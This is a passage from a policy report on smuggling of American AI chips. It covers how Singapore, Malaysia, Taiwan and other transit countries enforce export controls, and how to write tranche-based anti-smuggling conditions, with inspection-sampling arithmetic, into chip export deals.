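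Intelligence is easier to use to stop a sale than to punish one. Prosecutors may have to show the defence how they obtained their evidence, and an agency may prefer losing the case to revealing a source. BIS can put a company on the Entity List or warn a supplier without disclosing as much.

Gerut reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wants to go further and merge BIS with the Treasury's sanctions office and other agencies. A merged agency could share information more easily, but the reorganisation would occupy many of the same people for years. A joint team could start work much sooner and would show whether the intelligence agencies have enough useful information to justify a merger.

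Better software could also find leads in records the government already holds. For example, BIS could search export declarations for the oddities in the filings for Hsu's chips, such as a blank classification. The search would also flag careless but honest exporters, and somebody would have to check every result. With 19 leads already waiting for each agent, more leads alone would only lengthen the queue, so BIS needs software that also ranks cases by the number of chips at stake and the chance of stopping them.

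### Prosecutions and talks with Beijing

Burnham warned in spring 2026 that the administration should not drop smuggling prosecutions to win trade concessions from China. There is no public sign that it has done so. Federal agents arrested the California technology executive in October, and prosecutors charged Shao in December.

American presidents have bargained over export enforcement before. In April 2018, BIS cut ZTE off from American parts for breaking an earlier settlement, and the company soon halted its main operations. President Trump intervened after talking to Xi Jinping, and that July BIS lifted the ban in return for ZTE paying another $1 billion and replacing its management. In November 2025, the administration suspended the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

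Some penalties are easier to trade away than others. The government can take a company off the Entity List without going to court. Prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop an indictment, though judges rarely refuse. After a conviction, the president would have to grant a pardon or shorten the sentence, which would draw more attention. Congress could make quiet bargains harder by requiring notice before the Commerce Department eases restrictions on anyone accused of diverting AI chips.

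Dropping even a minority of cases could change whether smuggling pays. On the $180 million deal, a smuggler with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught would lose $9 million on average if the government always seized the chips and collected the full fine. If it dropped one fine in four, the smuggler would break even.

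## What transit countries have done

Most of the servers in the largest smuggling cases went through Taiwan or South-East Asia, where American investigators have no police powers. A local government can search a company's buildings, demand its bank and customs records, stop its goods at the port and put its managers on trial. When BIS officers checked on Megaspeed in Singapore on 24 June 2025, the visit was voluntary, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). By contrast, Singapore's police questioned the company's chief executive, Alice Huang, the same day and impounded her passport to keep her available for their own inquiry.

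### Why US export rules are not local law

Police enforce the laws of their own country. A Singaporean company that sends an H100 to Shenzhen without a US licence breaks American law, and its owners risk arrest if they travel to the United States. They commit no crime in Singapore unless they also break a Singaporean law. When asked about the Super Micro indictment in April 2026, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said Singapore would "only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026)). Malaysia's trade ministry takes almost the same position. Both governments add that they expect companies to take foreign controls into account, but a company that fails to do so doesn't necessarily break local law.

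Shanmugam has said that Singapore will, however, enforce controls that many countries have agreed on, as Chua reports in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. The main such agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 governments draw up common lists of sensitive goods and then write them into their own laws. The US limits on AI chips are not on those lists. They are unlikely to be added, because the members decide by consensus and Russia is a member.

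A transit government can act against smugglers by controlling the chips under its own law, as Malaysia has done since July 2025, or by prosecuting smugglers for lying, as Singapore has done. The second approach can reach much of the trade because smugglers usually have to invent an end user to get the chips. False customs declarations are also an offence in most countries.

### Singapore's fraud case

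Singapore's police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day. The investigation began with an anonymous tip, and Home Affairs Minister K Shanmugam stressed that the tip did not come from any government. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), Dell and Super Micro supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Investigators suspected false statements about the servers' final destination. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as for a wilful breach of US export law.

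The charges concern a group of companies called Aperia. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 its chief executive, head of sales and chief financial officer conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that another company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep the servers and lease them out. In July 2026 prosecutors added further charges, including money laundering, and also charged four companies (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The power to freeze assets may deter smugglers more than an American fine that BIS can't collect.

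Prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, on 13 November. Two companies linked to Shi bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 purchases, and Shi faces one charge for each purchase (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026)). Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. If each server held eight chips, that is about 7,300 chips, which would have cost $244 million at the price in the Zheng case. Prosecutors have also charged both companies, bringing the total to five people and six companies.

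The case is the most substantial known prosecution in any transit country, but it has moved slowly. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by July 2026, sixteen months after the first charges, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). One reason is that prosecutors need evidence from abroad to prove that a statement about the end user was false, including the supplier's correspondence from the United States and records of where the servers went after Malaysia. Shanmugam asked the US and Malaysian governments for help in March 2025.

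This cooperation went badly in the Megaspeed inquiry. The US began investigating the company in 2024 and Singapore in February 2025, but Singapore says it learned of the American interest only on the day of the June check. Its police wanted information from Super Micro, which gave "limited cooperation", and on 7 July 2025 they asked the US authorities for help. They have repeated the request several times since September 2025 and say they have received little. American prosecutors may have had a good reason for withholding information, since they were probably already investigating people at Super Micro and would not have wanted to warn them.

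In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over Megaspeed's declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, issued a warning and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left that day. Three weeks later the United States unsealed the first Super Micro indictment, and in December it added the allegations about Megaspeed. The police did not have the American evidence when they made their decision, though nobody has shown that it would have supported a charge against her in Singapore.

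US agencies have described the June visit as more cooperative, and the headline of The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) presents it as a joint check. The two accounts agree on the date and the interview, but it is unclear whether they agree on who organised the visit. Garekar's *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (2026) reports that officials from both countries discussed the case in Washington in mid-November and agreed to keep talking. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November that the investigation would continue (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)).

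Singapore says it wants to protect its reputation as an honest place to do business. It also wants to correct the impression that it is a large destination for smuggled chips. A minister told parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue, and that the rest of the sales billed there were for goods sent elsewhere. That correction is useful, but it is weak evidence about smuggling, because a broker can arrange a diversion from an office in Singapore without any server staying there. The servers in the Megaspeed inquiry went through to Malaysia without entering the local market.

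### Malaysia's permit

Malaysia first responded to the Singapore case by investigating (SAYS's *Nvidia AI Chips Allegedly Shipped To Malaysia After Passing Through Singapore*). Later in March 2025, officials said there was no evidence of diversion. By July, the government had nevertheless made the chips subject to its own law.

Since 14 July 2025, companies have needed a permit from Malaysia's trade ministry to export high-performance American AI chips from the country or send them through it. The ministry imposed this rule under an existing law on sensitive goods, the Strategic Trade Act 2010. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) sets out the ministry's position and adds that giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offence under a separate law.

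The permit requirement gives Malaysian officers a reason to hold a server leaving the country without a permit, even if its owner has otherwise broken only American law. A smuggler must now either apply to the ministry or risk being caught breaking Malaysian law. But officers still have to find the server, and a smuggler who describes it as an "adapter", as someone did with Hsu's chips in New York, will not apply for a permit.

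Malaysia has a larger gap in its oversight of imports. A company needs no permit to bring AI chips into the country, and data centres don't have to disclose their end users. The ministry therefore knows who applies to export chips, but has no list of who imported them. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Washington for the importers' names, which his officials could use to track shipments in a public registry, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

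The request is reasonable, but the US government may not have a complete list either. Until November, most sales to Malaysian buyers needed no US licence, and a server shipped from Taiwan would not appear in American export declarations. Nvidia and the server builders have some of the names, and Malaysian customs has the import declarations. Malaysia could fill much of the gap by making importers report each chip's serial number and address. This would burden importers far less than an import licence, because they would not have to wait for approval.

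No seizure or prosecution under the permit rule is publicly known. When reports about Megaspeed became a scandal in November 2026, Johari at first said that its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia. It also denied having cleared either company. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry called these visits routine monitoring (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

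Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that day that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Singapore had said the day before that it sought information from the countries where the servers went. Both statements could be true if the Singaporean police had asked informally. But Malaysia did not need a foreign request to check its own customs records, and it announced the check sixteen months after the permit rule took effect.

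The inquiry has since grown, and a deputy minister said on 19 November that customs and other enforcement agencies would help with it (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). A few days later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Malaysia then ordered the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to host those companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them. The order applies an American blacklist inside Malaysia, which goes further than the country's statements about foreign controls would suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion in the listing but did not say that any took place. A Malaysian prosecutor would therefore still need other evidence.

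If the expensive servers that SemiAnalysis traced from Malaysia to China in 2026 contained American AI chips, each shipment needed a permit under the permit rule. The ministry could test compliance fairly cheaply by comparing its permits with Malaysian export declarations and China's import figures, then investigating wherever expensive servers left without one. Publishing the number of permits granted and refused would also help outsiders judge whether the rule has changed anything.

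### The timing of Malaysia's decision

Malaysia introduced the permit while it was negotiating with Washington over tariffs and chips at the same time.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Singapore says that servers in its fraud case went to Malaysia |
| Late March | Malaysia's trade minister tells the *Financial Times* that Washington wants every shipment of Nvidia chips monitored |
| 2 April | The United States announces a 24 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods, then suspends most of it for talks |
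| 4 July | Bloomberg reports a draft US rule to restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand |
| 7 July | President Trump threatens Malaysia with a 25 per cent tariff from 1 August |
| 14 July | Malaysia introduces the permit |
| 31 July | The United States sets Malaysia's tariff at 19 per cent |

The permit came ten days after the report of the draft rule and a week after the tariff threat. American pressure very probably affected the timing. But Malaysian officials had known since March what Washington wanted, and they could have been preparing it for months. The dates can't show how much the draft chip rule, the tariff threat and the embarrassment of the Singapore case each contributed.

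Malaysia did not get visibly better treatment than Thailand on tariffs or chips in return for its permit. Thailand was in a similar position but had introduced no comparable permit. The same draft rule named both countries, and although Thailand had faced a threatened tariff of 36 per cent, both countries ended up with tariffs of 19 per cent. Washington did not issue the draft rule against either country in 2025, and in November 2026 it imposed licence requirements on both. The permit may still have helped Malaysia in the talks that led to its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States.

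### Taiwan, Indonesia and Thailand

Taiwan can act earlier than the others because so many of the servers start there or pass through its factories. It requires permits to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Prosecutors can therefore treat an unauthorised export as an offence without proving that somebody deceived a supplier.

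In June 2026, Taiwanese authorities searched Super Micro's Taiwan branch and two listed technology companies in a second round of raids over alleged illegal exports of AI servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Chen (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly expands AI server smuggling probe, searches Supermicro and listed firms*. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung also detained a person in connection with Albatron, a Taiwanese technology company (Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). These investigative steps do not show that any of the companies broke the law.

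Taiwan's own cases matter because it has no extradition treaty with the United States, so a suspect who stays there is much more likely to face a Taiwanese court than an American one. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and has an interest in keeping advanced chips from China's armed forces. Its server builders also earn a great deal from the AI boom and would suffer if Washington began to treat Taiwan as an unreliable place to ship from.

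Indonesian officials have given the clearest example of direct help to an American investigation. Earlier in 2026, they raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found unused server racks without the AI chips, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). This suggests nobody ever installed the chips there, although somebody could have removed them. An inspection like this is much stronger evidence than an unanswered email from BIS.

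Thailand has done less in public. Press reports in May 2026 placed Company-1, the customer at the centre of the Super Micro case, in Bangkok, but there is no public sign of a Thai raid, seizure or charge over the company. Thailand's main law on sensitive exports dates from 2019 and covers goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A prosecutor would struggle to apply it to commercial servers without evidence of military use. Charges of fraud or false customs declarations would be more promising, especially since the end users English allegedly invented in the Zheng case were also Thai companies.

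In November 2026 Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would look more closely at companies, especially data centres. Thailand has money at stake because investors plan to build data centres there worth about 750 billion baht, or more than $20 billion (Thailand Business News, *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline*, 2026). The new US licence rule exempts American-owned buyers, which could give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators in Thailand, according to The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). Local operators therefore have reason to want a Thai government that can vouch for them.

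### Hong Kong, India, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates

Hong Kong is a poor candidate for cooperation. Its government enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries, and its leaders answer to Beijing. US export rules treat it as part of China, so a controlled chip that arrives there without a licence has already been smuggled. Hsu's first shipment flew from Singapore to Hong Kong, so Singapore was the last place where a willing government could have stopped it.

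C4ADS traced shipments through India and Vietnam that were small enough for local officials to overlook. Neither country is publicly known to have prosecuted anyone over AI chips. Customs services in both countries could search for the importers that C4ADS found and at least learn whether they are still trading.

The United Arab Emirates is a different case because it matters mainly as a buyer of very large numbers of licensed chips. In May 2025, when it and the United States announced plans for a huge AI data centre complex, it promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, including protections against diversion. There is little public evidence yet of how its officials have used those protections.

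### Powers and reasons for caution

| Government | Legal grounds | Action by early December 2026 | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Fraud, false declarations, money laundering | Raids on 22 sites; charges against five people and six companies | Its reputation as a trading centre |
| Malaysia | Export and transit permit; customs law | Checks with customs; orders to data centres | A data centre boom; trade with both powers |
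| Taiwan | Its own export controls | Two rounds of raids; a detention | American support; server exports |
| Indonesia | Police powers | A raid at the FBI's request | Data centre investment |
| Thailand | Fraud and customs law; a narrow export law | A promise of closer scrutiny | Planned data centres |

Singapore and Taiwan have shown that they are the most willing to investigate and that they have the staff to do it. Malaysia's law is better suited than Singapore's to stopping chips at the border, but Malaysia has used it less visibly. Its government has too few records and probably too few people who can tell an AI server from an ordinary one, though none of these governments says how many officers it assigns to chip smuggling. Thailand's intentions are harder to judge, because its promise to scrutinise companies won't be tested until officials have to close one down.

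Malaysia also has the most to lose from doing too little or too much. Teoh reports that data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion) of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 per cent of the total, compared with 0.4 per cent in 2021. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves Chinese customers. Most of that business is presumably rental, so Malaysia could prosecute people who divert chips without affecting it. The November US rule on remote access is harder for Malaysia to support because it threatens the rental income.

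Anwar has said that Malaysia will enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth RM233 billion, but will not accept conditions that stop China or other countries from investing. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, and a government that openly enforced American controls for Washington could expect Beijing to object. A government that enforced those controls simply because Washington had issued them would also find it harder to refuse to enforce China's. In October 2025 China announced rare earth controls that would have applied to sales between foreign companies outside China, although it soon suspended them. Singapore's fraud charges and Malaysia's permit avoid this difficulty because each government is enforcing its own law.

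Doing too little can also hurt a transit country's economy. YTL Power, whose group hosts AI data centres in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value in the week the Megaspeed scandal broke, as investors tried to gauge how much business it did with Megaspeed. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. On 6 December Anwar called the US restrictions "quite worrying" but said the situation was under control for now, and two of his ministers are assessing the impact (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

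## How to write an anti-smuggling condition into a chip export deal

An anti-smuggling condition makes present or future chip exports depend on specified action against diversion. Since November 2026, the US government has been able to withhold licences from locally owned companies in Malaysia and Thailand if those countries' governments ignore smuggling. A condition can require chips to have security features, or buyers to accept audits and file reports. It can also require the partner government, meaning the government of the country that receives the chips, to act through its laws, inspections, prosecutions and data sharing.

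### Binding the chip, the buyer or the government

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, written by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress and published by rebuilding.tech, would attach the condition to the chip. It builds on the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS has declined to enforce. Under that rule, a company in most countries could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would cut the limit to about 200 in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, India and other places with a high risk of diversion, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. To get certified, a chip maker would have to show that it and BIS can regularly verify that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country, or that the chip becomes much less useful there.

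If smugglers bypassed the security feature, BIS could revoke that model's certificate, and the limits would never have been looser than the original ones. But revocation would hurt only the maker's future sales, and the smugglers would keep the chips they already had.

The guidelines that BIS wrote for data centres seeking approved status under the Diffusion Rule are a detailed model for conditions on the buyer. The owner must account for its chips twice a year, site by site, including any lost, damaged or resold. It must report thefts and losses in transit within 30 days, keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits. BIS can revoke its status if it fails to comply, a threat that a real cloud company would take seriously but the owners of a shell company would not. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a copy of the regulations, still contained these terms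 in late August 2026, so officials would not have to start from nothing.

Stopping shell companies takes the local government's police and customs powers. A BIS licence can't require a foreign government to use them, because it binds only the exporter and the buyer. BIS can instead tell the government which licences it will approve if the government takes certain steps. Under the data centre guidelines, a company based outside the closest US allies already needs "a government-to-government arrangement" between its own country and the United States, and it may lose its status if either side ends the arrangement. The guidelines don't specify what the government must do about smuggling.

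### What existing and attempted instruments ask

| Instrument | Asked of the partner government | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | General assurances that it will protect chips | BIS and other US departments | Its data centres may lose approved status |
| Draft for Malaysia and Thailand, 2025 | No duty publicly known | Not public | Not public |
| Draft global rule, 2026 | Reportedly, more investment in US data centres | Commerce, through licences | Presumably, no licence for large orders |
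| American AI Exports Program | No anti-smuggling duty in the founding order | – | – |
| US–Malaysia trade agreement | Alignment with US export controls | Each government judges the other | Consultations where practicable, then action under domestic law |
| US–UAE agreement, May 2025 | Closer security rules, with protections against diversion | Not public | Not public |
| MATCH Act, as introduced | Matching controls on chipmaking equipment in 150 days | US agency heads | US controls extend to that country's equipment |

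The Diffusion Rule came closest to a general system of conditions. It put 18 allies in a top tier with almost no limits, kept the existing bans on China and other arms-embargoed countries, and placed all other countries in a middle tier. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), buyers in each middle-tier country could together receive the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their government signed an arrangement with the US government. Approved data centres had a separate, much larger allowance.

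The rule set two tests for a country to join the top tier. Its government had to have "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies", and local firms had to be likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Taiwan qualified but Singapore did not. The rule didn't list the measures, so a middle-tier government could not tell which law or inspection programme would move it up.

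The terms for doubling the quota were also vague. A government had to assure Washington of its commitment to protect the chips "consistent with U.S. national security interests". The White House described these arrangements as covering export controls, technology security and clean energy. Neither text required a government to inspect a data centre, share customs records or investigate a smuggler.

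The quota also had a large gap, because orders of up to 1,700 chips did not count towards it. Thirty shell companies could have ordered 51,000 chips in a year, slightly more than the national quota, although sellers would have had to notify BIS of the larger shipments. With Burga's limit of 200 for ordinary chips, the same companies could have ordered only 6,000.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS promised a replacement when it abandoned the rule in May 2025. The unissued draft for Malaysia and Thailand came next, with no public list of steps either government could have taken to avoid its limits. Malaysia introduced its export permit without any stated promise of what it would receive in return.

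The next attempt was a draft worldwide rule, which the Commerce Department sent to other agencies in late February 2026. The Edge Singapore reports that BIS would have reviewed chip exports case by case. The draft's condition on foreign countries was financial. Even close allies would have had to invest more in American data centres to buy large quantities of chips, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)).

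Three days later the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, launched the American AI Exports Program. Researchers at Fudan University describe it as separate from the draft rule and parallel to it. Under a July 2025 executive order, groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and software for foreign customers. Selected packages receive government finance, diplomatic support and faster export licences.

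The Institute for Progress (IFP) urged the department to attach resale limits, record-keeping duties and audit rights to every package that gives a foreign country direct access to many advanced chips. For known smuggling hotspots, IFP suggested that Washington also require location checks and "consider mandating that foreign partners take anti-chip smuggling enforcement measures". That is the clearest proposal for a condition on the partner government, but IFP does not specify which measures would count.

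The programme is a good place to try such a condition because it offers governments more than permission to buy. Finance is a limited inducement, though. IFP estimates that the two main US finance agencies can lend about another $305 billion over six years, for every kind of project, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. A wealthy buyer will probably care more about getting a licence quickly than about finance.

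The Gulf agreements of May 2025 are hard to judge from outside. The United Arab Emirates' public promise to guard against diversion has no deadline or penalty. IFP reports that American officials spent a year in intensive talks on the Emirati agreements, so stricter private terms may exist.

### Malaysia's promise to align with US controls

The broadest published commitment by a transit government is in the *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed on 26 October. Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process, and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them. Malaysia must also cooperate, as far as its law allows, in restricting dealings with companies on the Entity List. Its recent order barring data centres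 from hosting Megaspeed is an example of such cooperation.

These words are broad enough to cover the AI chip controls. It is less clear whether "in force" refers only to controls that existed at signing or also to later ones, such as the November 2026 licence requirement. The agreement contains no obligation specifically about chip smuggling. Article 5.3 requires Malaysia to combat transshipment, but only when traders use it to avoid American customs duties.

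If the United States believes that Malaysia has broken the agreement, it can act under its own law, after seeking consultations "when practicable". If Malaysia cooperates, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers export controls, but it is not required to, so Malaysia could inspect every data centre in the country and still have no right to more chips. The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments certify that they have finished their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Either government can leave with 180 days' notice.

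In Article 2.1, Malaysia promises not to use import licensing in a way that restricts American goods. A future condition that makes importers wait for a permit before bringing in chips could conflict with that promise, at least for chips that count as American in origin. Requiring importers to register each chip's serial number and address would be safer, since they wouldn't have to wait for approval.

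### The MATCH Act's deadline

The MATCH Act, one of the chip bills in the defence package, has the most precise timetable for a foreign government. It applies to countries that make chipmaking equipment, such as Japan and the Netherlands, and has nothing to do with smuggled AI chips. Its structure is still useful. The version introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out these steps:

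1. US agencies begin talks immediately, and within 60 days list the equipment and Chinese factories that the controls should cover.
2. After 90 days they brief Congress on which allies have not adopted the controls and what incentives might persuade them.
3. After 150 days they must certify that every supplier country has adopted matching controls or extend American controls to equipment from those that have not.
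4. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a government is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the delay serves US national security.

If the president signed such a text in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027 and the extension would end in late August. Negotiators may have changed these periods in the defence bill. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the American controls respond to allies that "cannot demonstrate progress" in 150 days. The House bill is stricter, because an ally that made progress would get only the extension.

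Under the bill, the agencies "may" lift the American controls once an ally complies, but they "shall" reimpose them within 60 days if the ally later weakens its own. A government that changes its law therefore has no assurance of relief, even though the penalty for later weakening it is mandatory. A chip deal should make the reward for compliance as firm as the penalty for a breach.

### Drafting the condition

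Negotiators should begin with actions the partner government controls. It can order customs officers to examine outgoing servers, and it can require importers to register chips and admit inspectors, but it can't order an independent court to convict anyone. A new law may also need parliament's approval, so the government could promise to introduce a bill by a certain date and use its existing powers in the meantime.

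The next step is to record a baseline of what the government already does and which chips are already in the country. Malaysia has required export permits since July 2025, so a deal would gain nothing from a promise to introduce them, but it would gain from a promise to compare them with customs records every month. The registry should list existing chips before the first new ones arrive. Otherwise, a company could show inspectors old machines in place of new ones it had diverted.

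Each duty then needs to specify what evidence will show compliance, who will produce it and by what date. For example, BIS can use a dated report to check whether officers visited a site within 14 days of a failed location check, but it can't check a promise to "strengthen enforcement". The United States has to accept some duties too. Singapore had trouble getting American evidence in the Megaspeed inquiry, so a partner government could fairly insist that the time limit for investigating a company start only when Washington has supplied the evidence it promised.

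Releasing the chips in batches gives the partner government a continuing reason to meet the condition. The Diffusion Rule set a similar schedule for approved national data centre companies, raising each company's limit in a country from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Those limits rose automatically, but in a conditional deal each increase should depend on a check that the government is meeting the condition. BIS should also license each batch separately, because withholding a new licence is easier than revoking one for an order that the buyer has already financed.

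The deal should name the trigger that stops the next tranche of chips. The trigger should be specific enough that both sides can tell when it has been met, such as the partner government refusing an inspection or ignoring a diversion report for 60 days. The deal also has to state who decides whether it has been met. The Commerce Department promotes AI exports through one office and polices them through BIS, so the decision should include departments that don't have a sales target, such as State and Defense.

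A government then needs time to correct the problem. Thirty days is reasonable for finding a missing repair record, but changing a law could take the 150 days that the MATCH Act allows. No new chips should arrive during either period, because they could be stockpiled before the problem is fixed. The MATCH Act addresses a similar risk: before extending an ally's deadline, US agencies must tell Congress what they have done to stop China from stockpiling equipment during the delay.

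The last step is to state how the partner government regains access. If BIS withheld a tranche because an inspection was refused, it could release the chips once inspectors had visited the site and found those already delivered. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) criticised the rule for offering no clear path into the top tier, but still favoured leaving the exact requirements open to preserve American bargaining power. That makes sense before a deal, but a government that has signed one will have little reason to keep trying to comply unless it knows what will restore its supply.

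All this takes staff. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that the Biden administration needed months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and they doubt officials could negotiate dozens of separate agreements. BIS could reduce the work by using the same core text for every country and negotiating only the baseline, the size of the tranches and a few local legal duties.

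### An invented package of 100,000 chips

Suppose a government agrees on a package of 100,000 chips for six data centre companies. At the price in the Zheng case, the chips would cost about $3.3 billion. BIS divides them into four tranches of 25,000, each worth about $830 million. Every duty stays in force after the tranche that introduces it.

| Tranche | What the government must do first | Evidence |
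|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make unlicensed re-export an offence and register existing chips | Published law; registry open to BIS |
| 2 | Register every chip in tranche 1 and admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice | Registry entries; inspectors' reports |
| 3 | Visit every site with unexplained silent chips within 14 days | Dated visit reports |
| 4 | Answer requests for customs and company records within 30 days | A shared log of requests and replies |

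Between tranches, inspectors test one chip in each of 300 servers chosen at random from all those delivered so far. They have to decide how many missing chips should stop the next release. Stopping it for a single missing chip would often punish bad record-keeping. At the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, about nine chips in 2,000 needed replacing each year, so an owner who forgot to record half of those replacements would appear to be missing roughly 0.2 per cent of its chips.

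If a share f of the chips is missing, the chance that 300 checks find no gap is (1 − f)^300. If 0.2 per cent are missing, that chance is about 55 per cent, so an honest country would fail a rule that allows no gaps about 45 per cent of the time. Over three rounds of 300 checks, its chance of failing at least once would exceed 80 per cent. The table compares this rule with one that allows up to three gaps.

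| Share actually missing | Chance of a stop if one gap is enough | Chance of a stop if it takes four gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 45 per cent | Under 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 3 per cent | Over 99 per cent | 98 per cent |

The four-gap rule is much fairer to honest owners and still catches large losses, but it becomes less likely to catch a loss of a given size as the package grows. A loss of 750 chips is 3 per cent of the stock after the first tranche but only 1 per cent after the third, when the chance of a stop falls to 35 per cent. Inspectors could restore that chance to 98 per cent by testing 900 servers, but this would raise the chance of wrongly stopping a country with a 0.2 per cent gap to 11 per cent. A 30-day period for finding repair records would make such an error an inconvenience rather than a lost sale.

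Suppose the first check goes well, but after the second tranche inspectors can't find nine of the 300 chips they sample. The best estimate is that 1,500 of the 50,000 chips delivered are missing, with a plausible range from about 700 to 2,800. BIS holds back the third tranche. All nine had been delivered to one company, which received 8,000 chips.

Within the 60 days allowed, the government searches the company's warehouse, stops its imports, gives BIS the shipping records and refers its managers to prosecutors. Inspectors have found every sampled chip at the other five companies, so BIS releases 21,000 chips to those five and withholds the 4,000 meant for the suspect company. The company can apply again after it has accounted for the missing chips and passed a full inventory. If the government had refused the search, BIS would have withheld the whole tranche.

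After the fourth tranche, BIS has no more chips to withhold under this deal. It could keep some leverage by reserving the last 5,000 chips for a year, or by making the next package and future upgrades depend on continued inspections. Starting with smaller tranches would limit early losses but leave more chips in the final delivery, when the incentive to cooperate is weakest.

### How a threshold can punish honest reporting

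A simpler deal might stop exports whenever a government reports more than 500 missing chips. One country might lose 600 chips and, because it keeps good records, detect and report 540 of the losses. Another might lose 2,000 but detect and report only 200. The first country would not get its next tranche, but the second would, even though it lost more than three times as many chips.

The threshold also gives a careful government a reason to hide what it knows. If its officials discover that 600 of 50,000 chips have disappeared, reporting the loss will certainly stop the next tranche, which is worth $830 million. If they stay silent, the sample of 300 servers will stop it only about half the time.

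The deal should therefore treat a loss that the government reports promptly differently from one that inspectors discover. If the government reports a loss within 30 days and then investigates it, sales to the company concerned would stop but the rest of the tranche would go ahead. An unreported loss would count towards the trigger, and proof that officials had concealed it would stop the tranche immediately.

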